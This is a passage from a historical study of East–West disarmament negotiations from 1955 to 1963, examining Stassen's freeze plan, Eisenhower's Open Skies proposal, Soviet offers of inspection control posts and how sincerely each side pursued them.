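His own plan was a freeze, which he considered the best available agreement. Both sides would disclose their armaments, stop producing and testing nuclear weapons, and admit inspectors with unrestricted rights, but they would keep the weapons they already had. He thought that no one could verify total nuclear disarmament, because inspectors could not find every existing weapon. But he also expected that the Soviet Union would become able to destroy the United States if the arms race continued.

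Under a freeze, a few hidden bombs matter little because both countries keep hundreds. When Vice-President Richard Nixon pointed out that the plan would eventually have to include communist China, which raised the awkward question of American recognition, Stassen replied that an agreement between the two main powers would be enough for the first five or ten years. The United States would keep its own large arsenal during that time, he argued, so it need not worry much if Moscow smuggled a few bombs to Beijing.

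According to the State Department, Eisenhower told the Council he largely agreed that the prospects for abolishing nuclear weapons were poor. He wanted more attention to controls on aircraft, submarines and missiles, because a hidden bomb is much less useful without a means of delivery. He asked the departments to comment by 1 July and warned them against leaks. If the Russians learned what Washington was assuming, he said, they would take it as their minimum and press for further concessions. The need for secrecy also prevented the United States from telling Moscow or the public yet that it was about to stop seeking abolition.

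Both the American and Soviet plans would have ended nuclear tests and the production of nuclear weapons. Stassen demanded much stricter inspection than Moscow had offered, but the two governments could have discussed these bans without requiring proof that old stockpiles were gone. Instead, the departments spent June arguing about Stassen's plan. The table summarises their positions, based on Condit.

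| Participant | Position in June 1955 |
|---|---|
| Stassen | Freeze arms at existing levels under inspection, as a first step |
| State Department | Include some nuclear and conventional cuts in the first step, and hold out some hope of eventual abolition |
| Defense Department | Continuing the arms race is preferable to any agreement likely to be attainable; any American plan should include China |
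| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Seek a comprehensive programme in careful phases, after or alongside a settlement of other major disputes |

On 16 June the Joint Chiefs objected that Stassen overrated his plan as a protection against surprise attack and neglected the danger of smaller wars. They also doubted that the United States could easily leave a treaty after a serious Soviet violation, because world opinion would hold it back. And they did not believe that Moscow would accept a freeze that left it militarily inferior. This last objection was strong, because Dulles himself recommended the plan partly to freeze American atomic superiority, which gave the Soviet Union an obvious reason to refuse.

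Stassen revised the plan a week later. He added limits on conventional weapons, foreign bases, troops abroad and military budgets, and allowed a government to take counter-measures if another party seriously violated the agreement. The Joint Chiefs still objected, and Wilson endorsed their objections in a memorandum to the president on 28 June.

When the Council met again two days later, Eisenhower and Dulles disagreed with Wilson and the Joint Chiefs. Eisenhower said that a freeze could be a basis for negotiations, which would show whether Moscow had changed its position on inspection. Dulles warned that without some progress the United States might lose allies and the use of their bases. He also believed that internal difficulties had made Soviet leaders want some reduction in arms. Wilson answered that he wanted real progress on political disputes, though he did not insist on settling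 all of them beforehand. The inspection system in Korea had not impressed him. Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, added that effective inspection would require vast policing and spying systems on both sides.

Eisenhower wanted to negotiate, but seven weeks after the Soviet offer he had not approved a plan for doing so. He postponed a decision and ordered another study of inspection.

Western officials often complained that Moscow made disarmament depend on political conditions. But the Joint Chiefs wanted arms control to follow political settlements or proceed alongside them, a sequence close to the one they disliked in the Soviet declaration. Their conditions differed from Moscow's but would have made an early agreement just as unlikely.

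### Calculations in London, Paris and Bonn

The Foreign Office wrote a tactical plan for the 1955 talks at the end of January, and by 10 February it saw a British initiative for the coming session as a way to test Soviet sincerity. A committee of officials had also examined how general disarmament would affect the rearmament of West Germany. These preparations make it harder to see the Western concessions of that spring simply as steps towards a treaty that London expected to sign.

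A government that wanted a treaty would also have had reason to test whether Moscow was serious, so testing alone does not show a hope that Moscow would fail. The British response on 10 May, when Moscow accepted the Anglo-French timing for the nuclear ban, matters more. The British government welcomed the answer and asked for time to study it, but did not tell Moscow what more it would have to do to pass the test.

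Before the summit, the NATO foreign ministers met in private in Paris to agree on a common line. According to the summary record of the North Atlantic Council (1955), Dulles told them that the Soviet proposals "marked an advance". But he doubted their sincerity, because the political conditions might let Moscow put off the useful parts indefinitely. He added that inspection would have to apply to Western industry too, and might reveal some industrial processes to the whole world. He asked his colleagues whether they were prepared to give Soviet inspectors the same access they were demanding for themselves, but the record contains no direct reply.

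Several ministers were more concerned about NATO than about inspection. Heinrich von Brentano of West Germany said Moscow was trying to separate his country from the West and get American troops out of Europe. Antoine Pinay, the French foreign minister, insisted on keeping the alliance and opposed a neutral Germany, though he was willing to meet legitimate Soviet security needs. Paul-Henri Spaak of Belgium feared that Moscow could pose as the champion of disarmament, and said the West wanted disarmament first and political concessions as a result.

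Three months later, on 25 October, Macmillan almost reversed this order, telling the same Council that progress on disarmament would depend to a great extent on progress over German reunification and European security. He also admitted that the West was not ready to produce a workable plan for controlling nuclear weapons. Officials had considered controlling first nuclear materials and then the means of delivery, but new technology kept making their ideas out of date. A month later, Macmillan complained to the Commons that Moscow had never accepted control. His complaint was weaker because he did not tell the House that the Western governments had no workable nuclear control plan of their own.

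The British and French governments were more closely tied to abolishing nuclear weapons than Washington. They had proposed it in June 1954 and had suggested in April 1955 when the ban should begin. At Geneva they told the Americans that they were in no position to oppose a reference to banning the bomb.

### Open Skies at the Geneva summit

When the four leaders took up disarmament on the afternoon of 21 July, Bulganin began by saying that the Western governments had still not given their views on the May proposal. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* shows that he then submitted a revised version. He asked the leaders to agree on force levels for the great powers, to ban nuclear weapons in stages, and to promise meanwhile not to be the first to use them.

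Eisenhower did not reply point by point. He said that the United States had found no inspection method that could ensure the elimination of nuclear weapons or establish a country's true military spending. He thought many past disarmament plans went further than inspectors could verify. He asked the leaders to instruct their Subcommittee delegates to give priority to studying inspection. Arms cuts would come later, to the extent that a proven system could guarantee them.

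Eisenhower then proposed Open Skies, an exchange of blueprints and aerial photography between the United States and the Soviet Union. He presented it as a first step against surprise attack that they could take at once.

Free overflights and mutual inspection of military sites had become an official proposal only in June, when a panel of government advisers recommended them. Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential assistant, discussed the idea in Paris with Stassen, Radford and others on 18 and 19 July. The group recommended it to Eisenhower and agreed to keep it secret from the British, the French and the rest of the American delegation. The Joint Chiefs had no formal part in the decision, although they had spent June criticizing in detail a plan that Stassen had worked on for two months. The American government could evidently act quickly when the president wanted a proposal of his own.

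The Western leaders gave the Soviet plan a little attention at Geneva, so historians who say they ignored it slightly overstate the case. Eden welcomed the May proposals because they included several British and French points, and he hoped the Subcommittee would pursue them soon. He also suggested a small experiment in which inspection teams, appointed by the military commanders on both sides, would supervise forces in an agreed strip along the line dividing Europe. These teams would have watched armies near the front, where fixed posts at Soviet railway junctions would have been least useful. Edgar Faure, the French prime minister, wanted governments to publish their force levels and military budgets and let inspectors check the figures. He too thought the Subcommittee should continue its work.

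The most direct exchange about the control posts took place at the buffet. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records how Eisenhower described it a week later. After Bulganin said that his government would study Open Skies, Khrushchev came over and told Eisenhower that he disagreed. He considered Open Skies impractical and mainly propaganda, and he asked Eisenhower to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. Eisenhower replied that he would take the Soviet plan if Moscow took his. By Eisenhower's account, Khrushchev did not answer and "ran out".

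Eisenhower told Khrushchev that inspection at ports and airports was impractical because it needed too many inspectors. Khrushchev answered that the purpose was to reveal any forward movement of armies, and Eisenhower concluded from this that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. The two men were worried about different kinds of attack. Observers at a junction could see troop trains, while cameras in the air could show bomber bases across a whole country, so a combined system would have covered more than either measure alone. At the Council, Eisenhower said that the United States should keep pressing for Open Skies, even if it had to accept some of the Soviet inspection proposals. He was treating the posts as a concession, and nobody in the recorded discussion asked what Western observers might learn by living at Soviet ports and railway junctions.

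Washington, too, had more than one purpose for the flights. According to Condit, Wilson asked the Joint Chiefs on 29 July to work out the details, keeping in mind both protection against surprise attack and the chance of obtaining other information "of great intelligence value". Soviet leaders suspected this second purpose. The same photographs can give warning of an attack and help to choose targets, so this does not show that Open Skies was a trick. Dulles urged his colleagues to treat the proposal seriously and not as a propaganda stunt. But American officials knew that the Soviet Union, which kept more secrets, would have to concede far more.

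The Americans also got the Soviet proposal for a ban on the bomb left out of the summit leaders' directive to the Subcommittee, without the public noticing. Dulles told the Council that opposing it openly would have been awkward, particularly if the United States had been alone in doing so. He said the government now had time to prepare public opinion so that nobody could use its position to call it an enemy of disarmament.

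Washington had also wanted the directive to instruct the United Nations to concentrate on inspection. Eisenhower had called inspection the priority in his speech, but his delegation gave up this request in return for a sentence linking German reunification to European security.

### The reservation of 6 September

Shortly before the Subcommittee resumed in New York, Moscow Radio said that the Soviet Union was willing to consider other proposals seriously, according to a newspaper report headed *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control*. On 30 August Stassen, who now led the American delegation, submitted an outline of Open Skies, based on a plan by the Joint Chiefs. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange lists of their forces, bases and military factories in stages, checking each stage with aerial photography and observers at key places on the ground before moving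 to the next. The American plan therefore already included something like the Soviet control posts.

A week later, 119 days after the Soviet offer, Stassen placed a reservation on all the disarmament positions the United States had taken before the summit, including the Western ceilings on armies that Moscow had adopted in May. Moscow could no longer accept these positions, although Stassen had not withdrawn them permanently.

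The American explanation was that nobody yet knew what inspectors could verify. This was a sound reason in the case of nuclear abolition. Before the Soviet offer, Strauss, Loper and Eisenhower had all doubted that anyone could verify abolition, so they had not invented the problem to escape an agreement. The Soviets had themselves warned in their proposal that international inspectors could not prevent secret weapons production.

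The same reason applied much less to the ceilings on armies, because barracks, tanks and hundreds of thousands of soldiers are far harder to hide than a few bombs. Macmillan told his NATO colleagues in October that control was easier for conventional arms and that reductions seemed possible, although he complained that Moscow had given no concrete plan for verifying them. The United States could have kept its offer on ceilings and made it depend on better inspection, but the ceilings no longer fitted the policy Stassen was developing. He wanted to begin by freezing forces at existing levels, whereas the spring proposal would have cut the American armed forces by about half.

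### Accepting the posts as part of a package

Bulganin replied to Open Skies in a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September. He professed to accept the idea in principle but objected that it left out both countries' allies. This omission would have favoured the United States, which kept many of its most important bases abroad. Bulganin also argued that photographs would not stop the arms race, and he referred Eisenhower back to the proposals of 10 May. The Joint Chiefs saw the letter as an attempt to replace Open Skies with a plan they had already rejected. They advised Eisenhower to press his own proposal and to insist that effective inspection come before general disarmament.

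Eisenhower, who was recovering from a heart attack, sent an interim answer on 11 October. He told Bulganin that, to create a better spirit between the two countries, the United States would accept the Soviet proposal to station inspection teams at key points. As Condit points out, such teams were already an integral part of the American plan for Open Skies. Eisenhower was offering Soviet-style posts together with the flights, as he had at the buffet in July, and not on their own.

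American officials worked out many of the details that the Soviet text had left open. On 19 October, the Joint Chiefs finished an inspection plan that would begin with a small trial. Each country would name one long-range bomber base, one base for aircraft supporting ground troops, one submarine base, one naval base, one army division and one army supply base. Inspectors would visit these places, photograph them from the air, compare what they found with the official data and test their communications. Inspection would spread to other forces, and later to nuclear storage sites, only after the trial had succeeded.

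The Joint Chiefs did not want complete access either. Ground observers would have checked only the outside of nuclear storage sites. Western delegates had spent the spring criticising Moscow for confining inspectors to agreed objects of control, but American officers now wanted their own limits on inspecting the most secret places. Both American and Soviet officers had good security reasons for their limits.

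A full inspection system would have needed a very large number of people. The Joint Chiefs estimated that ground inspection alone would need 35,738 military personnel, then sent the plan back to their staff because the number might look excessive. Eisenhower had told Khrushchev in July that control posts would need too many inspectors, but on 1 November his adviser Stassen proposed 280 ground posts inside the Soviet Union, combined with flights from four bases outside it. Stassen expected the whole system to need 20,000 to 30,000 inspectors, about thirty times as many people as the neutral commission in Korea first had, and to cost $600 million to $700 million a year.

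Stassen also wanted to offer more in return. He suggested modest cuts in conventional forces as part of Open Skies, inspection of American bases overseas, and an end to national nuclear tests as part of a comprehensive agreement. The Joint Chiefs refused to link any cuts to Open Skies because they wanted a proven inspection system first. They also called an end to testing unacceptable, and the Atomic Energy Commission objected to it too. Wilson supported the Joint Chiefs on 7 December and complained that Stassen's plan was too ambiguous to judge. Almost seven months after the Soviet offer, the American government still had no agreed disarmament policy.

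### The foreign ministers and the General Assembly

The four foreign ministers discussed disarmament in Geneva on 10 November. Vyacheslav Molotov said aerial inspection was too costly and would reveal so much that it would frighten people rather than reassure them, but that Moscow might accept it within a comprehensive disarmament plan. Dulles, in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, told Eisenhower that this was "something", because the Soviet government had never before accepted aerial inspection on any terms.

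Each side had now conditionally accepted the measure the other preferred. Eisenhower would accept the control posts if the Soviet Union accepted inspection flights, but that would have exposed much of Soviet territory without securing any cuts. Molotov might accept the flights if the United States agreed to disarm, but the United States would then have committed itself to cuts before testing the inspectors.

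The Western ministers had brought a joint proposal, which Dulles said they had worked out "through much anguish" over the preceding weeks. Five days later he told Molotov that they could not accept the Soviet draft. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Molotov’s Suite, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), one reason was that it seemed to take the work away from the Subcommittee and give it to the four powers and unnamed "other interested states". Dulles also rejected a passage saying the two sides had moved closer on the prohibition of atomic weapons. He said Moscow might have moved closer to the West, but nothing showed that it had. By then the American position had moved in the opposite direction.

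On 16 December, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 914 (X) by 56 votes to 7. It gave equal priority to the Open Skies flights, the control posts and any disarmament that governments could already carry out under adequate safeguards, and it urged the powers to keep seeking a comprehensive plan. It did not settle which side had to give way first. Western governments could fairly say that they had endorsed the posts, though Moscow could fairly answer that it had proposed them as part of a disarmament programme, not to accompany American reconnaissance flights.

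### How fair is the charge of failing to take up the offer?

The answer depends on which part of the Soviet plan is considered. Western governments refused outright to withdraw from Germany and close their overseas bases. They would almost certainly have refused even if they had trusted Moscow, because their alliance depended on American troops in Europe. But Bulganin dropped the demand to close bases from his revised plan in July, so that demand cannot explain what Washington did in September.

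The Americans changed their minds about nuclear abolition, and it is fair to criticise them for doing so secretively. For several months they let the Soviets bargain over the timing of a ban that Eisenhower no longer believed anyone could verify, and at Geneva they quietly kept the ban out of the leaders' directive. However, Eisenhower did state the problem openly in his summit speech, and it would have been reckless to sign an abolition treaty merely because the United States had once proposed one.

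The charge that Western governments were not ready to accept an agreement is strongest on the size of armies. The West had chosen the numbers and Moscow had accepted them, and doubts about finding hidden bombs were a poor reason to suspend those limits. The test ban also deserved more serious consideration. Early in 1955 Eisenhower had told reporters that he saw nothing to gain from a ban on hydrogen bomb tests outside a wider disarmament agreement. Both the Soviet plan and Stassen's included a test ban in such an agreement, but the Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it.

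"Failure to take it up" is too harsh a description of the Western response to the control posts over the whole of 1955. Eisenhower agreed in July to accept the posts if Moscow accepted Open Skies, included ground observers in his August plan, and repeated the offer in writing in October. His condition was demanding, and Khrushchev had already shown how much he disliked Open Skies. But Moscow did not offer the posts separately that year either, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to accept them without Open Skies.

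The delay is harder to defend than the condition. A government in the middle of a policy review could not have accepted a treaty in May, and the approaching summit was a reason to postpone decisions. But Western delegates could still have asked how many posts Moscow had in mind, who would staff them and whether they would include bomber bases, without committing themselves. Lodge had said in February that the talks would be useful chiefly for probing the Soviet position on inspection. Yet the Western majority adjourned them eight days after Moscow made a specific proposal on inspection.

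The American records contain little evidence that the West was about to sign a disarmament treaty. None of the American officials whose 1955 views Condit reports wanted to accept the Soviet programme. They were divided mainly between those who preferred an inspected freeze that preserved the American lead and those who preferred the arms race to any agreement they thought Moscow would accept. Eisenhower and Dulles, who were among the more willing, were ready to negotiate about inspection and probably to accept control posts as part of a bargain, but not to carry out the disarmament plan their own delegates had been defending in London.

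## Did Moscow mean the offer and keep to it?

American officials left detailed minutes of their arguments about disarmament, but the Soviet record is much thinner. Historians mostly have one official's rough notes on the Presidium, the small party committee that made the decisions. Some of the best internal evidence comes from a July 1955 plenum, a full meeting of the party's Central Committee, where Khrushchev and his allies attacked Molotov's record as foreign minister. One of their complaints concerned the disarmament talks.

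### What Soviet leaders told each other

Khrushchev's remark at this plenum about taking the initiative, which writers who doubt Moscow's sincerity have quoted, was about the formula for troop cuts. In *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Concluding Word*, Khrushchev (1955) explained why Moscow had stopped asking every country to cut its army by a third. If the Soviet Union had six million soldiers and the other side three million, he said, they would end up with four million and two million. Western governments would refuse, and would have convincing arguments. The Presidium had therefore decided to base the cuts on each country's territory, population and other conditions, and this gave Moscow "the possibility of taking the initiative". He did not mention the control posts, the test ban or the date 10 May.

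The passage is still useful evidence of Khrushchev's motives. He wanted to take the "trumps" out of Western hands and to stop looking like an opponent of disarmament, which are a propagandist's aims. But he also told a closed meeting of his party that the Western objection to the old formula was sound. A leader who cared only about appearances could have kept a formula that the West was bound to refuse.

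The speech also shows that the new position met resistance. According to Khrushchev, the Presidium instructed Molotov to tell Malik, the Soviet delegate in London, of its decision, but Molotov sent him a different directive. Molotov blamed a mistake in the ciphered telegram, and his colleagues gave him a warning. The Presidium seems to have made its decision by mid-March. If so, Soviet delegates kept defending the one-third cut for weeks after their leaders had given it up. The change of position on armies would also have come before West Germany joined NATO and before the West proposed a summit, so neither event could have prompted it.

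However, Khrushchev was not a neutral witness. At the same plenum, he and others accused Molotov of obstructing the Austrian treaty, but Foreign Ministry files show that Molotov's own officials had drafted the main concession on Austria in January. The charge about the telegram may be just as one-sided.

Khrushchev's argument over Austria shows how he thought about military positions. He told the plenum that he had asked Molotov whether he was for or against war. Khrushchev said the troops should stay in Vienna only if the Soviet Union was planning a war. Other speakers defended better relations with foreign countries as a way to gain strength. Bulganin (1955), in *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, N. A. Bulganin Address*, complained that Moscow had lost the best army in Europe, with 42 divisions, through the break with Yugoslavia. These leaders wanted less tension and expected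 to gain from it.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that Moscow hoped for an agreement. The Soviet delegation to the Geneva summit had secret instructions to pursue the 10 May proposals and press the Western governments to agree. A. A. Roshchin, a diplomat who helped write the proposals, later recalled that Moscow had expected a positive answer and that the American response was a disappointment. The instructions are the stronger evidence, because officials wrote them at the time and did not expect outsiders to read them. Roshchin published his recollections in 1988, when Soviet diplomats had good reason to stress earlier missed chances. Even the instructions show only that delegates were to seek an agreement, which a government can safely do when it expects the other side to refuse.

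Khrushchev spoke more bluntly to the leaders of the Polish party in Warsaw on 20 March 1956. He said Moscow should "move toward disarmament", but never so far that it endangered what communism had won. He complained that it was hard to get the marshals to agree to smaller armies. He also wanted to work on "the demoralization of NATO". A week later his government presented the most detailed inspection plan it had yet offered for conventional forces. Khrushchev evidently saw no conflict between negotiating cuts and weakening NATO, so his wish to weaken it does not prove that he would have refused to carry out the cuts.

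Soviet leaders were more divided over inspection than their public statements suggested. In October 1957 another plenum met to condemn Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister. Marshal Sokolovsky, the head of the General Staff, told the plenum that Zhukov had proposed letting American aircraft photograph Soviet territory. The General Staff had objected because the Americans did not know the exact coordinates of Soviet targets and could not get them from Soviet maps. The Presidium rejected the idea. Sokolovsky was helping to ruin a rival, so he may have exaggerated, but his reasoning helps explain why Moscow found fixed posts easier to offer than flights, since an inspector at a railway junction learns very little about the position of a factory 500 kilometres away.

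Historians who have worked in the Soviet archives describe the disputes over Austria, Yugoslavia and Germany at length, but they do not quote any Presidium discussion of how many control posts Moscow would have accepted, whether foreign officers could have lived at bomber bases, or what the leaders planned to do if the West agreed. This is a serious gap, and it means we have to judge the sincerity of the offer of control posts mainly from what Moscow later did with it.

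### A wider offer in March 1956

Bulganin's version of July 1955 kept the control posts and dropped several demands that the West disliked, including the closure of foreign bases. It also left out the May warning that governments could make nuclear weapons without inspectors finding out. The programme still ended with a nuclear ban, so the danger of secret production remained. The omission made little practical difference, because Western delegates had already taken up the warning and used it that autumn to argue for more research on control.

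The new limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men for smaller countries was a step backwards, because it was too low for the army West Germany was planning. Bulganin later dropped the figure from his letters to Eisenhower. NATO's *The Soviet Declaration on Disarmament of 17th November* (1956), a paper for the alliance's council, records speculation that Moscow might be willing to bargain over the limit.

Gromyko presented the next full plan on 27 March 1956. It dealt with conventional forces and left out the abolition of nuclear weapons, and it answered several questions about inspection that Western delegates had been asking for a year. Clemens and Griffiths describe these changes:

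- The plan finally listed the objects of control. They included military units, stores of equipment and ammunition, land, naval and air bases, and factories making conventional arms.
- Inspectors would no longer have to wait for a second stage before they could enter these places.
- The control organ would exist within two months of the treaty's entry into force and one month before the first cuts.
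- A special agreement would list the control posts, including posts at the parties' bases abroad.

In December 1955 Nutting had asked whether inspectors could enter barracks, depots and arms factories, and on paper Moscow had now agreed that they could. It had also partly met Spender's complaint that the control organ might arrive after the cuts began. The plan still did not say how many posts there would be, and it allowed only a month to put inspectors in place across several continents. Even so, Clemens and Griffiths conclude that it offered better opportunities to explore the control issue than the May plan had, and that most commentators at the time missed this.

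Leaving out nuclear abolition also made the Soviet position more consistent. Moscow had said in 1955 that inspectors could watch armies but could not be sure of finding nuclear bombs. A plan that limited inspection to armies and the factories that equipped them fitted that view much better than the original programme. Western delegates objected that the Soviet plan no longer covered nuclear weapons. Gromyko replied that linking nuclear and conventional disarmament had been a serious obstacle to agreement, and reaffirmed the May 1955 package for anyone who still preferred it.

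The Soviet Union also had self-interested reasons for the change. Without a ban on nuclear production, it could go on building the weapons in which it was behind. Gromyko also proposed several measures that states could adopt immediately, including one that would have denied atomic weapons to all troops in Germany. This would have stopped NATO from arming its forces there with the tactical nuclear weapons it was counting on, but would not have affected Soviet missiles and bombers farther east.

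Moscow clearly withdrew its offer of international supervision for a test ban, though it may have believed that other countries could detect explosions from outside. In May 1955 it had proposed an international commission to watch for tests. During 1955 and 1956 it came to argue that this required no special machinery, and in letters in the second half of 1956 Bulganin asked for an immediate ban without inspection. Moscow did not accept international supervision again until June 1957.

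In July 1956 Gromyko accepted the new Western ceilings of 2.5 million men for the three largest powers and 750,000 each for Britain and France, but only as a first step towards the lower ceilings of 1955. He again wanted a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 for other states. The West had by then raised its own figure for those states to 500,000, and Gromyko said it was not hard to guess where that number came from.

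### After Hungary

On 17 November 1956, less than two weeks after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, Bulganin sent Western leaders a long declaration on disarmament. NATO judged it a propaganda manoeuvre meant to divert attention from Hungary. More than half of the text had little to do with disarmament, and in one passage Bulganin boasted that Soviet forces could take Western Europe without using nuclear weapons. The timing supports NATO's judgement, though the declaration also contained an offer Moscow had not made before.

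Bulganin was now willing to consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces. By NATO's reckoning, Soviet aircraft could then have photographed all of West Germany and the Low Countries, much of France and part of eastern England. Western aircraft could have photographed East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and most of Poland, but only a small part of the Soviet Union. The text did not set the zone's northern and southern limits or explain how the flights would work. The NATO paper nevertheless acknowledged that Moscow was at least ostensibly trying to compromise with the United States.

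The declaration was worse than its predecessor on nearly everything else. It called for nuclear abolition and the closure of all foreign bases within two years, and it brought back the low ceiling on smaller armies. It kept the control posts, in almost the same words as in 1955, but dropped the detailed list of places that inspectors could enter. Instead, Bulganin promised a "rigid and effective" system of supervision with all the rights it needed. NATO thought a more detailed plan might follow if talks resumed.

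The talks resumed in London in March 1957, and on 30 April the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, proposed a set of partial measures, saying that the Western governments were not ready for a comprehensive programme. The mood had improved, and delegates now discussed one subject at a time instead of exchanging whole plans. But Zorin's terms for inspection on the ground were much weaker than Gromyko's a year earlier. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the control organ would mainly receive and examine information from governments. Zorin did not mention objects of control or the right to enter them.

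He also limited the posts to the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, the eastern United States and the western border regions of the Soviet Union. This reduction mattered fairly little for warning of a land war in Europe, because posts in those border regions could still have detected a build-up on the railways that would have carried Soviet reinforcements to Germany.

The change at airfields was more serious. In May 1955 Moscow had offered posts at airfields from the first stage. Zorin postponed them until the large powers had cut their armies to 1.5 million men and all countries had abolished nuclear weapons. Observers would therefore have reached bomber bases only after the bombers had lost their nuclear weapons, when they would have had much less to warn about.

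Zorin accepted in principle the American idea of aerial inspection zones in both Europe and the Far East, but drew them to cover many Western bases and relatively little Soviet territory. Soviet diplomats said privately that the boundaries were negotiable, but the talks ended before anyone could find out how negotiable they were. On 27 August Zorin spoke for ninety minutes against NATO and the "fruitless" negotiations, and Moscow then refused to take part in the Subcommittee any longer.

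### Later versions up to 1963

Moscow did not say how many posts it wanted until November 1958, during East-West talks in Geneva on surprise attack that produced no result. It proposed 28 posts in Warsaw Pact countries and 54 in the countries of NATO and CENTO, a Western-backed alliance in the Middle East. Six would be in the Soviet Union and six in the United States. Three or four officers from each side would serve at each post, under a chief from the host country.

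This settled one important question from 1955. Officers from the opposing side would have served at the posts, so Western governments would not have had to rely on neutral inspectors, as they had in Korea. The host-country chief was a weakness because he might have delayed reports or restricted movement. Moscow left airfields off its list of sites.

The numbers of posts and staff were low but not absurd. Six posts could not have watched the 19 railways that the CIA had counted crossing from the Soviet Union into Eastern Europe. But another 22 posts in Eastern Europe, if well placed, could have covered most of the 12 main routes leading west, although some would have had to watch ports and roads. At the Soviet staffing level, all 82 posts would have needed about 490 to 660 officers from the two sides, besides the chiefs and local staff. Stassen had wanted 280 posts in the Soviet Union alone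 and expected his system to need at least 20,000 inspectors.

Moscow attached political conditions to the offer. It said that the control posts would be of little use without a cut in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in both parts of Germany. Clemens and Griffiths cite the American disarmament specialist Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought that Moscow was willing to make concessions, though not large ones, to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands.

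The table compares the main versions and draws mostly on Clemens and Griffiths.

| Date | Posts | Access for inspectors | Aerial inspection | Nuclear terms | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 1955 | Ports, rail junctions, main roads and airfields, from the first stage | All objects of control, undefined, in the second stage | None | Test ban, then abolition by the end of 1957 | Two-year disarmament programme; closure of foreign bases |
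| 21 July 1955 | Kept | Broadly as in May | None | Ban in stages; no first use meanwhile | Wider disarmament programme; small armies limited to 150,000–200,000 |
| 27 March 1956 | Kept, with a special agreement to list them | Units, depots, bases and conventional arms factories | Left for later discussion | No abolition; separate limits on tests and on weapons in Germany | Cuts in conventional forces |
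| 17 November 1956 | Kept | General promise of effective supervision | 800 km on each side of the dividing line in Europe | Immediate test ban; abolition within two years | Closure of foreign bases; low limit on small armies |
| 30 April 1957 | Alliance territory, eastern US and western Soviet border regions; airfields postponed | Control organ examines governments' reports | Zones in Europe and the Far East | Separate test ban; ban on use | Advance agreement on deeper army cuts |
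| November 1958 | 82 posts, none listed at airfields | Three or four officers from each side at each post | Europe, eastern Siberia, western US, Iran, Japan and Okinawa | No nuclear weapons in Germany | Fewer foreign troops in Europe |
| September 1959 | No new terms; May 1955 offer recalled | Free access after complete disarmament | Possible after complete disarmament | Abolition in the last stage | Complete disarmament in four years, or separate partial measures |

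Khrushchev presented the 1959 plan to the UN General Assembly himself. He proposed abolishing all armies, but added that the 1955 proposals were still a sound basis for agreement. By then, returning to them would have required renegotiating almost every detail.

Over the next three years, Moscow held to the principle that inspectors could check the weapons a country destroyed but not the ones it kept. They could have watched a government scrap a thousand tanks without learning whether it had another five thousand. This was much narrower than the access to military units and depots that Gromyko had offered in March 1956.

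The Soviet Union made concessions on other old disputes. In a joint statement with the United States in September 1961, it agreed that no stage of disarmament should begin until the parties had verified the previous one. Soviet negotiators had refused this in 1955, when they insisted on fixed dates. In 1962 Gromyko suggested that both powers keep a small number of missiles until the end of the second stage, which would have reduced the danger from a hidden stockpile. But Soviet delegates would not discuss the details until the West accepted the principle.

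Khrushchev publicly proposed the posts again in July 1963, while negotiators in Moscow were completing the partial test ban treaty. He again linked the posts to measures in Germany. The treaty signed in August did not include control posts or foreign inspectors.

### Did Moscow back away?

For the first eighteen months, the record does not support the simplest version of the charge, that Moscow made a generous offer in May 1955 and withdrew it once it had served its purpose. Moscow kept the posts in every major plan. In March 1956 it also made its proposal for inspecting armies wider and more precise, naming the barracks and factories that foreign inspectors could enter. It probably would not have done this if it had feared that the West might accept.

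The charge is much more accurate from November 1956. Moscow first replaced the detailed rights of access with a general promise and then, in April 1957, left them out. It also postponed the airfield posts. Zorin could have defended the lighter controls because he was offering less disarmament, and Moscow had always said that control should match the disarmament being carried out. That defence does not work for the airfield posts, because in 1955 Moscow had offered them to warn of an attack, before any state had to give up a nuclear weapon.

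On other points, Moscow did not retreat steadily. It offered no aerial inspection in May 1955 but proposed larger and larger inspection zones from late 1956, though it drew them in its own favour. It abandoned supervision of a test ban and later restored it. It dropped the demand to close foreign bases, brought it back after Hungary, and in April 1957 asked only for an agreement on which bases could be closed within a year or two.

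Throughout, Moscow refused to accept the posts without some disarmament. Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 11 September 1956 that his ground inspection plan "has value only if" it formed part of cuts in arms and forces. Western governments therefore never had the chance to accept the posts as a separate measure.

The reasons the terms for ground inspection became worse are harder to establish. After Hungary, Soviet leaders had reason to keep foreign officers away from their troops in Eastern Europe. They may also have seen little point in repeating concessions that had brought no serious discussion. Their growing missile programme gave them more to hide, and the day before Zorin attacked the talks, Moscow announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. Clemens and Griffiths think that Moscow treated its comprehensive plans of 1955 and early 1956 relatively seriously, but put forward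 those of 1957 to 1962 mainly for propaganda and bargained more seriously over partial measures. Their distinction fits the changes in the table well, though they inferred it from the talks and had no access to Soviet decision papers.

### Troop cuts, Porkkala and the Soviet press

Moscow also announced cuts to its forces without waiting for an agreement, first of 640,000 men in August 1955, to be made before the end of the year, and then of a further 1.2 million in May 1956. In a radio interview that June, Bulganin explained that "there is nowhere a possibility of war breaking out", according to Papers Past's *No Possibility of War*. In July the Supreme Soviet of the USSR (1956), the country's parliament, called the cuts an act of good will and asked other parliaments to follow.

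By Khrushchev's figures, the Soviet Union had made almost exactly the first half of its proposed troop cut by the end of 1958, two years late and without a treaty. The figures, which he released in 1960 and the Swedish colonel Nils Lund summarised, put Soviet forces at 5.8 million in 1955. The May 1955 proposal set a ceiling of 1.5 million, which would have required a cut of 4.3 million men, half of them in the first year. According to Khrushchev, the Soviet Union removed 640,000 men in 1955, 1.2 million over 1956 and 1957, and 300,000 in 1958, or 2.14 million in all.

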